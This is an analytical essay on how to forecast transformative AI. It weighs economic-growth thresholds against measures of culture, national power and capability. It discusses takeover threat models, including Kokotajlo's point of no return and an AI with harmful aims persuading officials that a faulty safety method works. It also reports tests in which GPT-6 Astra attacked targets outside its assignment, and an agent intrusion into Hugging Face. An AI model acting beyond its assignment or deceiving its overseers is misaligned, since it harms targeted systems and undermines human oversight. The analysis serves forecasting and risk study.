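Culture can be measured, though advocates of economic criteria argue that it has no measures comparable to economic ones. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics since the 1980s. Researchers can search enormous collections of text and speech, and some governments survey how people spend their time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much popular content AI creates and how common close relationships with AI become. Forecasters could write questions about any of these measures.

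| Part of culture | What a forecaster could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Works | The share of the year's 1,000 most-streamed songs that AI mostly wrote | Many songs will be partly human and partly machine-made |
| Language | How often speakers use words that AI favours | People may drop a word once they associate it with AI |
| Beliefs and norms | The share of people who say religion is important to them | Beliefs change for many reasons besides AI |
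| Who passes culture on | Hours a week spent talking to chatbots and to people | Time-use surveys are infrequent and lack detail |

People have not agreed on a threshold for cultural transformation. If AI mostly wrote 500 of those 1,000 songs, some people would call it a transformation and others a change in how studios work. The growth thresholds of 6% and 25% are also matters of judgment. Economic and cultural change differ more in how people judge them: most people prefer more output to less, but they disagree about which cultural changes are losses. A Brazilian scientist who uses AI to write fluent English may feel that a barrier has gone, while a reader may miss the variety in writing styles. Forecasters can predict such a change without agreeing on whether it is bad, just as they can predict a fall in churchgoing.

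The causes of cultural change are harder to establish. Yakura and colleagues benefited from an unusual period of about 18 months when one model, with distinctive patterns in its output, dominated the market. People now use many models, whose influences are harder to separate. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish changes in meaning caused by machines from ordinary changes in language, but such methods are new.

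The tools used to measure culture can change as well. Yakura and colleagues noticed that speakers on YouTube seemed to start saying "um" more often around May 2020. The most likely explanation was that YouTube had switched to software that wrote the word down, so they transcribed every podcast themselves with a single program. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a related problem. AI's output becomes part of the record of human culture, and researchers then study that record with newer models trained on it. A forecasting question about culture would need to specify the software and the sample in advance, much as a question about GDP must specify which release counts.

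### Printing and economic growth

Printing is a useful test of whether large cultural effects come with large economic ones. *Technohybridism* cites Farrell and colleagues' argument that large AI models are a cultural technology comparable to writing and print. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s. If world output grew by 0.1% a year before 1700, as Cotra estimated, it rose by only about 28% over the next 250 years. Even at 0.3% a year, it would have only slightly more than doubled. During that time, the Reformation split western Christianity, and rulers fought wars over religion that killed millions of people.

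Printing had economic effects, but they were mostly local. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities with presses by 1500 later grew considerably faster than similar cities without them, although economists had found no sign of printing in figures for whole economies. Printing's effect on religion was easier to see. The economist Jared Rubin estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Cities with presses may also have differed in other ways, such as literacy. Rubin tried to allow for this by using each city's distance from Mainz, which affected how early printing reached it, but that distance could be related to other influences on religion.

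Economies before 1700 barely grew, no matter what people invented, so AI might affect output much sooner than printing did. Printing may also have made the Industrial Revolution possible by spreading scientific and technical knowledge. Even so, under a test that required growth to speed up tenfold, printing would not have counted as transformative until the nineteenth century, about two hundred years after the Thirty Years' War ended.

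## Shifts in political and military power before economic growth

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could change who holds power before it changes output, and much faster than printing did. Printing helped to divide Europe's churches centuries before world growth sped up. His concern is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could be a long period rather than a single day, and it could come well before any AI system controls a government or an army. A forecaster who waits for growth to rise might therefore notice the danger too late.

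### Growth and danger as separate effects

Kokotajlo argues that world growth will speed up only after AI advances, because nothing else, including fusion power, space mining and 3D printing, seems likely to raise it much within twenty years. Faster growth and a point of no return caused by AI would both follow from advances in AI, but they may require different AI abilities, and those abilities may take different lengths of time to have their effects.

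Suppose AI gains the abilities needed for rapid growth in year *c*₁, and growth rises *d*₁ years later. AI gains the abilities that could cause a point of no return in year *c*₂, and that point comes *d*₂ years later. Growth gives a warning only if

*c*₁ + *d*₁ < *c*₂ + *d*₂

The table uses invented dates. In every row, the useful abilities arrive in 2030 and the dangerous ones in 2033, with a one-year delay before the point of no return.

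| Delay before growth rises | Growth rises in | Point of no return | Warning from growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2032 | 2034 | Two years |
| 4 years | 2034 | 2034 | None |
| 6 years | 2036 | 2034 | None, and growth rises two years too late |

Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to come together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. This supports the modest claim that growth is a poor guide to when the danger will come. In a later review of his essay, he also claims that the point of no return will probably come first. The argument so far doesn't establish this stronger claim, because not knowing the order of two events is no reason to favour either order. But the modest claim is enough to weaken the case for purely economic criteria, which depends on large political effects coming with or after large economic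 ones.

The strength of Kokotajlo's argument depends largely on how fast growth must be to count as a warning. When a commenter asked, he suggested 9% a year or more. AI could raise world growth from 3% to 8%, adding roughly $5 trillion to output every year, without reaching that level. His argument is therefore much stronger against using the 25% threshold in the Metaculus question than against watching for smaller economic signs.

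### Routes to power without growth

New AI abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems and become cheaper later. A system that replaces office workers has to cost less than their wages, but a government or political faction might pay far more for good advice. Kokotajlo imagines one very capable system that costs $1 million a day to run, or $365 million a year, which is about 0.04% of a $900 billion military budget. In another of his scenarios, a system about as capable as a person costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, 400 times the $25 limit that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set. That system would fail their test no matter how much power it gave its owner. It is less clear whether advice from one very capable system could shift the balance of power, since governments already have clever advisers and often ignore them.

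In a new cold war, rival states might also keep most of the world's leading AI research off the market, so growth could stay at 3% even though the technology to raise it existed. This is a problem for tests based on recorded growth, but less of one for Cotra's definition, which depends on what would happen if people used the software wherever it was profitable. National accounts would still include government spending on chips and data centres, but they wouldn't show what those data centres could do.

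Causing a catastrophe may also be easier than speeding up the world economy. Faster growth requires improvements in thousands of industries, while an attacker may need to find only one serious weakness. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe but none could accelerate world growth. "Dozens" seems too many, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and even a large nuclear war might leave survivors who could rebuild. The comparison still holds for disasters short of extinction, because nuclear-armed states can destroy cities within an hour and no government knows how to triple the growth rate.

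Some of his scenarios involve no open struggle. An AI system with harmful aims might only need officials to believe that a faulty safety method worked and to keep ignoring the researchers who asked for more safeguards. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people might also lose influence gradually without any AI system planning it. In such cases, a measure of political power might be as slow to show the change as GDP.

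### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo cites the expansion of the European empires as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world economic growth rose noticeably only around 1850. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Kokotajlo thinks it was already fairly clear by 1700 whose culture would dominate the world, and that people elsewhere could do little about it.

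One reply to the essay uses population estimates to argue that growth was already unusual by then. Incomes per head changed slowly before 1700, so population is a reasonable substitute for output.

| Period | Population growth per year, Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

World population growth doubled during the two centuries of conquest, and would have risen further if diseases from Europe had not killed most of the people in the Americas. The reply compares this with a scenario in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with the strangest events happening during the second doubling. Output would grow about 10% a year during the upheaval, so a forecaster who looked at the leading countries would have some warning.

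Kokotajlo answered that an observer at the time could have dismissed the faster growth as noise or as recovery from earlier disasters. He accepted that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better guide than gross world product, and that the case supports him less than he had thought. However, the figures for Spain support him. Spain, the leading conqueror, took Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, but its population grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than before, so its growth gave little warning.

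The example is weaker outside the Americas. In 1700, about half the world's people lived in China and India, which Europeans did not yet rule. Britain took control of Bengal only after 1757, and European states conquered most of Africa after 1880, when world growth had already risen. Many thousands of local allies and smallpox also helped Cortés, and neither has an obvious equivalent in AI. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy, partly because it's unclear what in the history of empire would correspond to an AI system pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. The conquests show that power can shift a great deal before world growth does, but they are weak evidence of how likely AI is to cause such a shift.

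### More ways to be useful than dangerous

One objection to Kokotajlo is that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. He replies that faster growth would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to do enough of the dangerous tasks to cause a point of no return.

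A simple model shows that the strength of Kokotajlo's reply depends on how many skills AI would need to cause a point of no return. Suppose AI learns 100 tasks in random order, and growth passes the threshold once AI has learned 30. If any one of five particular tasks is enough to cause a point of no return, the chance that AI has learned at least one of them by then is about 84%. If there are instead five separate routes, each requiring three particular tasks, the chance that AI can complete any of them by then is only about 12%. The reply is therefore convincing if a single skill, such as persuasion, would be enough, but much weaker if an AI system would also have to hide its aims, acquire resources and plan over several years.

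The order in which AI gains abilities favours useful ones, since companies train AI for work that customers will pay for. But armies and intelligence agencies have other priorities, and many skills are both useful and dangerous. A system that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or help a thief exploit them, and the thief can start using it without the purchasing process a bank has to go through.

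In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett cited research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the dynamo can slow growth at first, as in the productivity J-curve. That would lengthen the delay before growth and support Kokotajlo's argument. But Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so firms could use each generation in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

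Some critics suggest using the market value of AI companies instead of economic growth, and Kokotajlo agrees that this would be considerably better. Investors pay for profits they expect years from now, so share prices can rise long before output does. But a secret government project has no share price. Share prices also reflect danger poorly, because an investor who correctly predicts the end of civilisation can't profit from it. And a company could build very powerful AI but have a low market value if competition kept its profits low.

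Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn, whether many people are worried, whether the leading systems differ from one another, whether several groups are close to the lead, and whether the world has become strange in other ways. He admits that this definition is imprecise but prefers it because it concerns what matters. The imprecision is a serious drawback, since two forecasters could agree on everything that happened in a year and still disagree about whether it had been strange.

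### Yudkowsky and Christiano on visible growth

In September 2021, Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, about whether rapid economic growth would come before AI powerful enough to end the world. Christiano had proposed that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. He expected very powerful AI to come some years before incredibly powerful AI, and to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year. Yudkowsky thought growth might stay at about 5% until an AI system suddenly ended the world.

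Christiano's argument relies on the profit motive. If someone could raise a large sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have profited by spending half as much on a system that merely transformed it. Investors would soon take such opportunities, so each system would be only a little better than the last, and its effects on the economy would be visible.

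Yudkowsky replied that a small improvement in technology can have a very large effect. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, but grows if it causes 1.001. He also noted that chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but less than a tenth of our impact on the planet. The decisive system might also come from an unusual project that attracted little investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

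They also disagreed about whether governments and firms would let AI change the economy in time. Yudkowsky argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that approval takes most of the remaining time. In his example, a company could develop the technology for fully self-driving cars, but the same technology could end the world years before the company got permission to sell them. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips leave plenty of room for growth, and that at least one country would probably allow it.

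Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on a bet about AI takeoff speeds. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepted that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would resemble the start of what Christiano predicted. But if Yudkowsky was right, he couldn't collect before the world ended. Years of 3% growth therefore shouldn't reassure a forecaster, because Yudkowsky also expects them before a catastrophe. Neither man was certain, and Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

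A later argument for Christiano's side uses the revenue of AI companies, which can be observed much earlier. Under its assumptions, general AI systems in a slow takeoff will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. In a fast takeoff, their highest annual revenue before that point could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue above $100 billion without explosive growth would cover four of the six steps and rule out two thirds of the possible fast takeoffs. Someone who began with even odds between slow and fast would then give a fast takeoff a 25% chance.

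Revenue has now reached about that level. OpenAI's sales were running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's sales at over $65 billion a year.

The calculation depends on a range that someone chose for the other side. One critic objected that a fast takeoff would begin with a new kind of AI, so the theory implies nothing about what today's systems will earn. The objection is logically fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. The revenue does show that AI can become a large business before either explosive growth or disaster. But it is only about a thousandth of world output, so it would hardly affect any of the growth tests.

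### Responses to AI in 2026

Governments and AI companies have already restricted advanced AI without waiting for rapid economic growth. In the clearest example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety rules. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company based this decision on what the model could do, before most customers had used it. OpenAI had also seen the danger in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

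Later tests supported the decision. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This behavior would not have shown up in GDP.

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China even earlier, in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, mainly because the chips could help China modernise its armed forces. Few of the AI abilities that concern officials today existed then, so they were acting on what they expected AI to do. The US government has since revised the rules several times. Nvidia's August 2026 sales forecast still included no revenue from data centres in China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes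 Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, though China's own policies may be part of the reason.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). By then, AI had demonstrated capabilities that gave both governments reason to worry, including in the attack on Hugging Face. But the summit also covered trade, so AI's capabilities may not have been the only motive for the dialogue.

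None of these decisions followed a large rise in measured growth. Even in early 2026, Soto and colleagues estimated that AI contributed less than one percentage point to American growth after subtracting imports. But governments may also have responded to *expected* growth. A country that believes AI will make its rival rich has an economic reason to withhold chips, as well as a military one.

These responses suggest that governments and companies already find signs other than GDP useful enough to act on, but they are not shifts in power. An export ban shows that officials think chips matter, but they could be wrong, and a dialogue between two governments may achieve nothing. The three examples also don't show that a point of no return will come before rapid growth. In one respect they count against Kokotajlo's more pessimistic scenarios, because people noticed the danger and acted while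 growth was still ordinary.

### Measures of national power

Forecasting shifts in power directly requires a way to measure power. GDP is the simplest candidate, since a richer state can pay for more soldiers and weapons. Political scientists have also long used the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world total in six areas: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. For example, a country with 20% of the world's population, 20% of its urban population, 50% of its iron and steel production, 25% of its energy use, 10% of its military personnel and 10% of its military spending would score 22.5%.

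This index would be a poor guide to the effect of military AI. If the same country replaced half its soldiers with more effective machines at no extra cost, its score would fall by about 0.8 points. Researchers doubted such indices long before modern AI. Tellis (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the suspicion that the old sources of national power had changed and that the indices no longer measured it properly.

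In *The power of nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that the usual measures exaggerate the strength of poor countries with large populations because they ignore what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its people. During the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, China's GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's. China's army had 800,000 troops, but Britain won with a force that began at about 7,000.

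Beckley therefore tries to measure net resources, meaning what a country has left to use against rivals after meeting its costs. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book on American power, compares this to a balance sheet, which subtracts liabilities from assets. Good figures for all the costs don't exist, so he multiplies GDP by GDP per head as an approximation. The idea of combining the two came from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*.

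Multiplying GDP by GDP per capita gives GDP squared divided by population. If China had twice Britain's output and fifteen times its population, Britain's score would be nearly four times China's. Beckley finds that net measures such as this one predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures do.

When power is measured as GDP multiplied by GDP per person, the results still depend on how one measures output. American GDP is about $31 trillion, and China's is about $20 trillion at market exchange rates but around $40 trillion after adjusting for China's lower prices. China has roughly four times as many people, so the United States scores about ten times as high as China at market exchange rates and two and a half times as high after the price adjustment. A forecasting question about which country was ahead would have a clear answer,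 but one about the size of the lead would not. All these measures also leave out how much each side is willing to suffer, and anyone relying on them would have predicted an American victory in Vietnam.

Beckley's approach uses economic figures differently, but it doesn't help much with the kind of shift that concerns Kokotajlo. A country's score on Beckley's measure would rise a hundredfold if AI made its output ten times larger without changing its population, but would stay the same if AI let it disable its rivals' communications. Forecasters might do better with questions about particular events, such as whether a government will lose control of its capital to a force that relies on autonomous weapons. Such questions are easy to settle, though each covers only a small part of power.

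### Adoption and long-run power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best argument for still paying attention to the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting power more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout their economies than by inventing it first or dominating the industry that produces it. Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States through its strength in electronics, but it did not, and American firms used computers more widely.

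If AI follows the same pattern, a laboratory's secret model will matter less than whether millions of firms and public offices learn to use ordinary ones. Power would then shift along with productivity, so economic figures would be the right thing to watch, but not the figures most forecasters use. If two equally large economies grow at 3% and 2% a year, the first will be nearly 50% larger after 40 years. That is enough to change the balance of power between them, even though neither growth rate comes close to any of the proposed thresholds.

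Ding's cases also took decades and left the losing countries free to catch up. Kokotajlo worries that a brief lead in AI might be enough to prevent that. The atomic bomb partly supports both views. The United States spent about $2 billion developing it during the Second World War, roughly 1% of one year's output, and changed the military balance without a noticeable effect on economic growth. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and the United States had not turned its monopoly into lasting control over its rival. A lead in AI would be more dangerous if whoever held it could use it to stop others from building their own AI, and we can't tell from past growth rates whether that will be possible.

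## How the choice of criterion changes a forecast

Two people can expect the same future and still give different odds that advanced AI will arrive by some date, because one judges its arrival by what machines can do and the other by economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people about both AI capabilities and growth in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The typical economist in their survey expected growth to stay within its historical range even if AI came to outperform people at most kinds of work.

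### Capable AI and ordinary growth

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Answering took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers to compensate. Only two of the 69 came from the group of prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates.

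Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, write a novel that needs only normal editing, and drive a taxi anywhere a person could.
- Rapid progress: no freelance programmer can outperform AI. It can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive and finish years of research in months or days, and robots do housework faster than most people.

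In the scenarios, the AI only has to exist, cost no more than a suitable professional earned in 2025, and be about as reliable; nobody has to use it. Respondents estimated the chance that an expert panel, meeting at the end of 2030, would most often choose each scenario as the closest match. Economists on average gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. AI experts gave rapid progress 16%, and superforecasters gave it 13%.

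Respondents then forecast the American economy, first allowing for all their uncertainty about AI and then assuming that a particular scenario came true. The table shows the median answers. The typical respondent thought growth had a 90% chance of exceeding the low end of each interval and a 10% chance of exceeding the high end.

| Group | US growth per year, 2045–2049, all scenarios | US growth after rapid progress | 80% interval after rapid progress | Labour force participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
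|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation was about 62% when the survey ended. Economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progressed slowly, largely for reasons other than AI, such as an ageing population. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute to AI only about half of the fall to 55%, or roughly 10 million workers.

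The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that firms adopt new technology slowly and unevenly. One economist pointed out that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. Others expected trade wars, lower immigration or climate change to offset part of the gains, or shortages of electricity and chips to limit firms' use of AI. One economist also doubted that GDP would record all the benefits, such as those of free chatbots.

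Another respondent argued that AI would raise growth mainly while industries were adopting it, after which growth would fall back. The survey could miss such a rise because it asked about 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 but not the fifteen years in between. If growth jumped to 25% a year from 2034 to 2038, output would triple, yet 3.5% could still be the right answer for the late 2040s. The economists' emphasis on slow adoption suggests that few of them expected such a boom, but their answers don't rule it out. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have drawn answers towards those rates.

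### Missing the thresholds

The median economist's forecast of 3.5% American growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress is well below every published threshold for advanced AI. Those thresholds apply to world growth, however, and the United States produces somewhat more than a quarter of world output. If America grew by 3.5% a year, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 7% for world growth to reach the contest entry's 6%, and by about 33% to reach the Metaculus question's 25%. China sustained 7% growth for decades, but the world outside the United States as a whole never has.

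Rapid AI progress would also narrowly miss the entry's labour test, the easiest of its economic tests. Economists expect that if AI could outperform every freelance programmer and run companies, mining, construction and manufacturing together would shrink from about 13% of the American labour force to 8% by 2050. That is a fall of about 38%, and the entry requires 40% by a deadline seven years earlier.

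Opinions varied widely around the median. The typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 7% or more after rapid AI progress, so American growth could well exceed 6%. A quarter of the AI experts put their central forecast at 10% or higher, but no group's median was close to 20% or 30%.

The choice of criterion also matters in the forecasts that cover all scenarios. The typical economist gave only a 10% chance that American growth would reach 5% in the late 2040s. The economists' median chance of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most work by 2030, was also 10%. (The average was 14% because some economists gave much higher odds.) In these typical answers, 5% growth is no more likely than rapid AI progress, although it has nearly twenty more years to happen.

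Some respondents whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, according to a shorter account of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some said it was unclear whether output from an economy expanding into space would count as American, and others thought that the United States might no longer exist.

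Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% if the question stopped making sense, for example because human economic activity had ceased. One economist entered −100% as the pessimistic forecast for 2050 and 20% as the optimistic one, and called such numbers "somewhat meaningless". A few answers like this barely affect a median, so the economists' interval after rapid progress still starts at +1.0%. The published interval alone does not show that some respondents feared extinction.

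### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

A growth forecast combines a view about how likely rapid AI progress is with a view about how it would affect the economy, so forecasters who disagree about both can predict the same growth. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Another gives it a 10% chance but expects growth of 10% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Both predict average growth of 2.8% (0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 2% = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%).

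Karger and colleagues divided the total variance of the economists' growth forecasts into parts to find out which kind of disagreement matters more. For 2025–2029, about 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from differences in the growth they expected in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from differences in the odds they gave to the scenarios. The results for 2045–2049 were similar. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

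Some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI, since two people may imagine different machines when they read "rapid" progress. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed that robots would lag behind software, and Karger and colleagues think such differences had little effect. They also compared their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regularly surveyed group of experts whose members gave rapid progress higher odds in February 2026 but made nearly the same economic forecasts. If this pattern holds more widely, answers to questions about growth will mostly reflect what forecasters think about adoption, bottlenecks and regulation.

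### Similar numbers for different events

The contest entry gives AGI by 2043 a 13.86% chance, with a range from 6.98% to 20.67%. That is almost the same as the economists' 14% for rapid progress, but the two forecasts have different deadlines and concern different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest entry | AI does almost any task at a competitive cost, or an economic threshold is crossed | By 2043 | 13.86% |
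| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | An expert panel most often chooses "rapid" from three descriptions | End of 2030 | 14% |
| LEAP experts | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | Before 2100 | 80% |
| Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* | World output rises 25% above its previous peak | Counted from the arrival of AGI | 3.35 years |

The contest entry's own forecast mixes several definitions. It starts from four earlier forecasts and adjusts each to 2043, assuming that the probability builds up at a steady rate. One of them, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives a 52% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build AI that can plan and act strategically, and will have good reason to build it. The others are Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts of transformative AI and Davidson's forecast of AGI. The weighted average of the four adjusted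 forecasts is 24.8%, which the entry then lowers to allow for cheap labour abroad, recessions and other obstacles.

None of those four forecasts was about world growth of 6% or a 40% fall in a sector's labour. If growth takes years to respond to AI, 24.8% is too high a starting point for the growth test, however good the original forecasts were. The obstacles may correct for some of that delay, but the entry doesn't estimate the delay separately. (Carlsmith's forecast should also come to 22.8% by 2043 on the entry's method, not the 21.9% it uses, though the average barely changes.)

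LEAP's AGI forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050. The panel puts the chance of such agreement at 80%, so its estimates imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. A reader who saw only "AGI in 2050" might think the chance was 50%.

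The Metaculus estimate, from 69 forecasters as of July 2026, is of the time between AGI and rapid economic growth, not of when AGI will arrive. The question's title doesn't make clear whether a positive number means that growth comes before or after AGI, but AI presumably has to exist before it can speed up growth that much. The wording excludes recoveries, so the question would remain open if world output fell by 20% and then rose by 25%, which would only return it to its starting level.

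The 3.35-year gap can't be added to LEAP's 2050 to predict explosive growth in 2053, because the two forecasts define AGI differently. The gap is also estimated only for futures where both events happen, so it doesn't measure the chance that growth never reaches 25%. Opinions differ greatly about the delay between AI and growth. Metaculus forecasters expect a gap of a few years, while the typical economist expects growth of 3.5% nearly two decades after rapid progress.

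### Five futures and five rules

The errors are easier to see in futures where we know whether AGI exists. Here it counts as existing even if nobody uses it. Each of these imagined futures runs to 2043:

- Abundance: machines do almost all work, and most existing goods become nearly free. People spend their money on new goods whose output grows slowly, so world growth stays at 3%.
- State AI: a few governments have AI that can do almost any job, but reserve it for their armies and intelligence agencies. Growth stays at 3%, and employment hardly changes.
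- Investment boom: companies build data centres and power stations for AGI that never arrives. World growth averages 6.5% for three years.
- War: there is no AGI, and a major war keeps world growth at or slightly below zero for ten years.
- Fast automation: AGI spreads through the economy, machines replace most workers, and growth reaches 30% a year.

The table applies the Metaculus threshold and the contest entry's three economic outcomes to each future. In the last column, any one of the three outcomes is enough, as in the entry, and an outcome that persists for three years counts as lasting.

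| Future | AGI? | 25% growth in a year | Lasting growth of 6% | Lasting growth of 0% or less | Large sector loses 40% of its workers | Any of the entry's three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Yes | False negative | False negative | False negative | Correct | Correct |
| State AI | Yes | False negative | False negative | False negative | False negative | False negative |
| Investment boom | No | Correct | False positive | Correct | Correct | False positive |
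| War | No | Correct | Correct | False positive | Correct | False positive |
| Fast automation | Yes | Correct | Correct | False negative | Correct | Correct |

The 25% threshold gives no false positives here but misses two of the three futures with AGI. Combining the entry's three tests detects the abundant future but gives a false positive in each future without AGI. The labour test does best, though partly because the list leaves out cases it would get wrong, such as AI replacing a fifth of the workers in every sector.

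People in the abundant world would have far more of everything they have now, as well as new goods, but a forecaster who had bet on 25% growth would lose. Trammell calls it absurd to treat such a world as evidence that bottlenecks had prevented AGI from having radical effects.

A longer waiting period would make it less likely that an investment boom alone could pass the test. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so adding three percentage points to growth in a $100 trillion world economy means spending about $3 trillion more each year than the year before. Companies could hardly keep that up for ten years without earning something from it. But if the test required ten years of fast growth, a real acceleration that began in 2036 could not pass until about 2046, after the contest's deadline.

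The war would no longer count if the rule required AI to have caused the stagnation. Someone would then have to judge whether it had, and reasonable people could disagree if two countries fought over chip factories or if autonomous weapons made the destruction worse.

Public economic statistics would not reveal the state's secret AI system in this example, because output and employment barely change. Adding more economic thresholds would not help. Capability tests could reveal the system, but only if outside evaluators had access to it.

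### More thresholds or a single index

Forecasters can widen an economic criterion by adding thresholds for health, political freedom or culture and counting any one of them as sufficient. The criterion would then include changes that output doesn't measure, such as AI greatly lengthening lives while growth stays at 2%. Forecasters could still check whether each threshold had been met, but every added one creates another chance of a false positive.

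Suppose there are five tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive by the deadline. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Requiring two tests out of five cuts this to about 2%, but a change that affected only one domain would no longer count. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an event such as a major war could reduce output, employment and life expectancy together and meet even the stricter rule.

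A composite index combines the measures into one number. It can reflect moderate changes in several areas even when none crosses a threshold, and anyone can calculate it once the weights are public. But the result can depend on who sets the weights. In two of the economists' forecasts for around 2050, growth is 1.5 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while average life satisfaction is 0.2 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10. An index of these two measures would be higher under rapid progress only if its designers treated a percentage point of growth as worth more than about 0.13 points of satisfaction.

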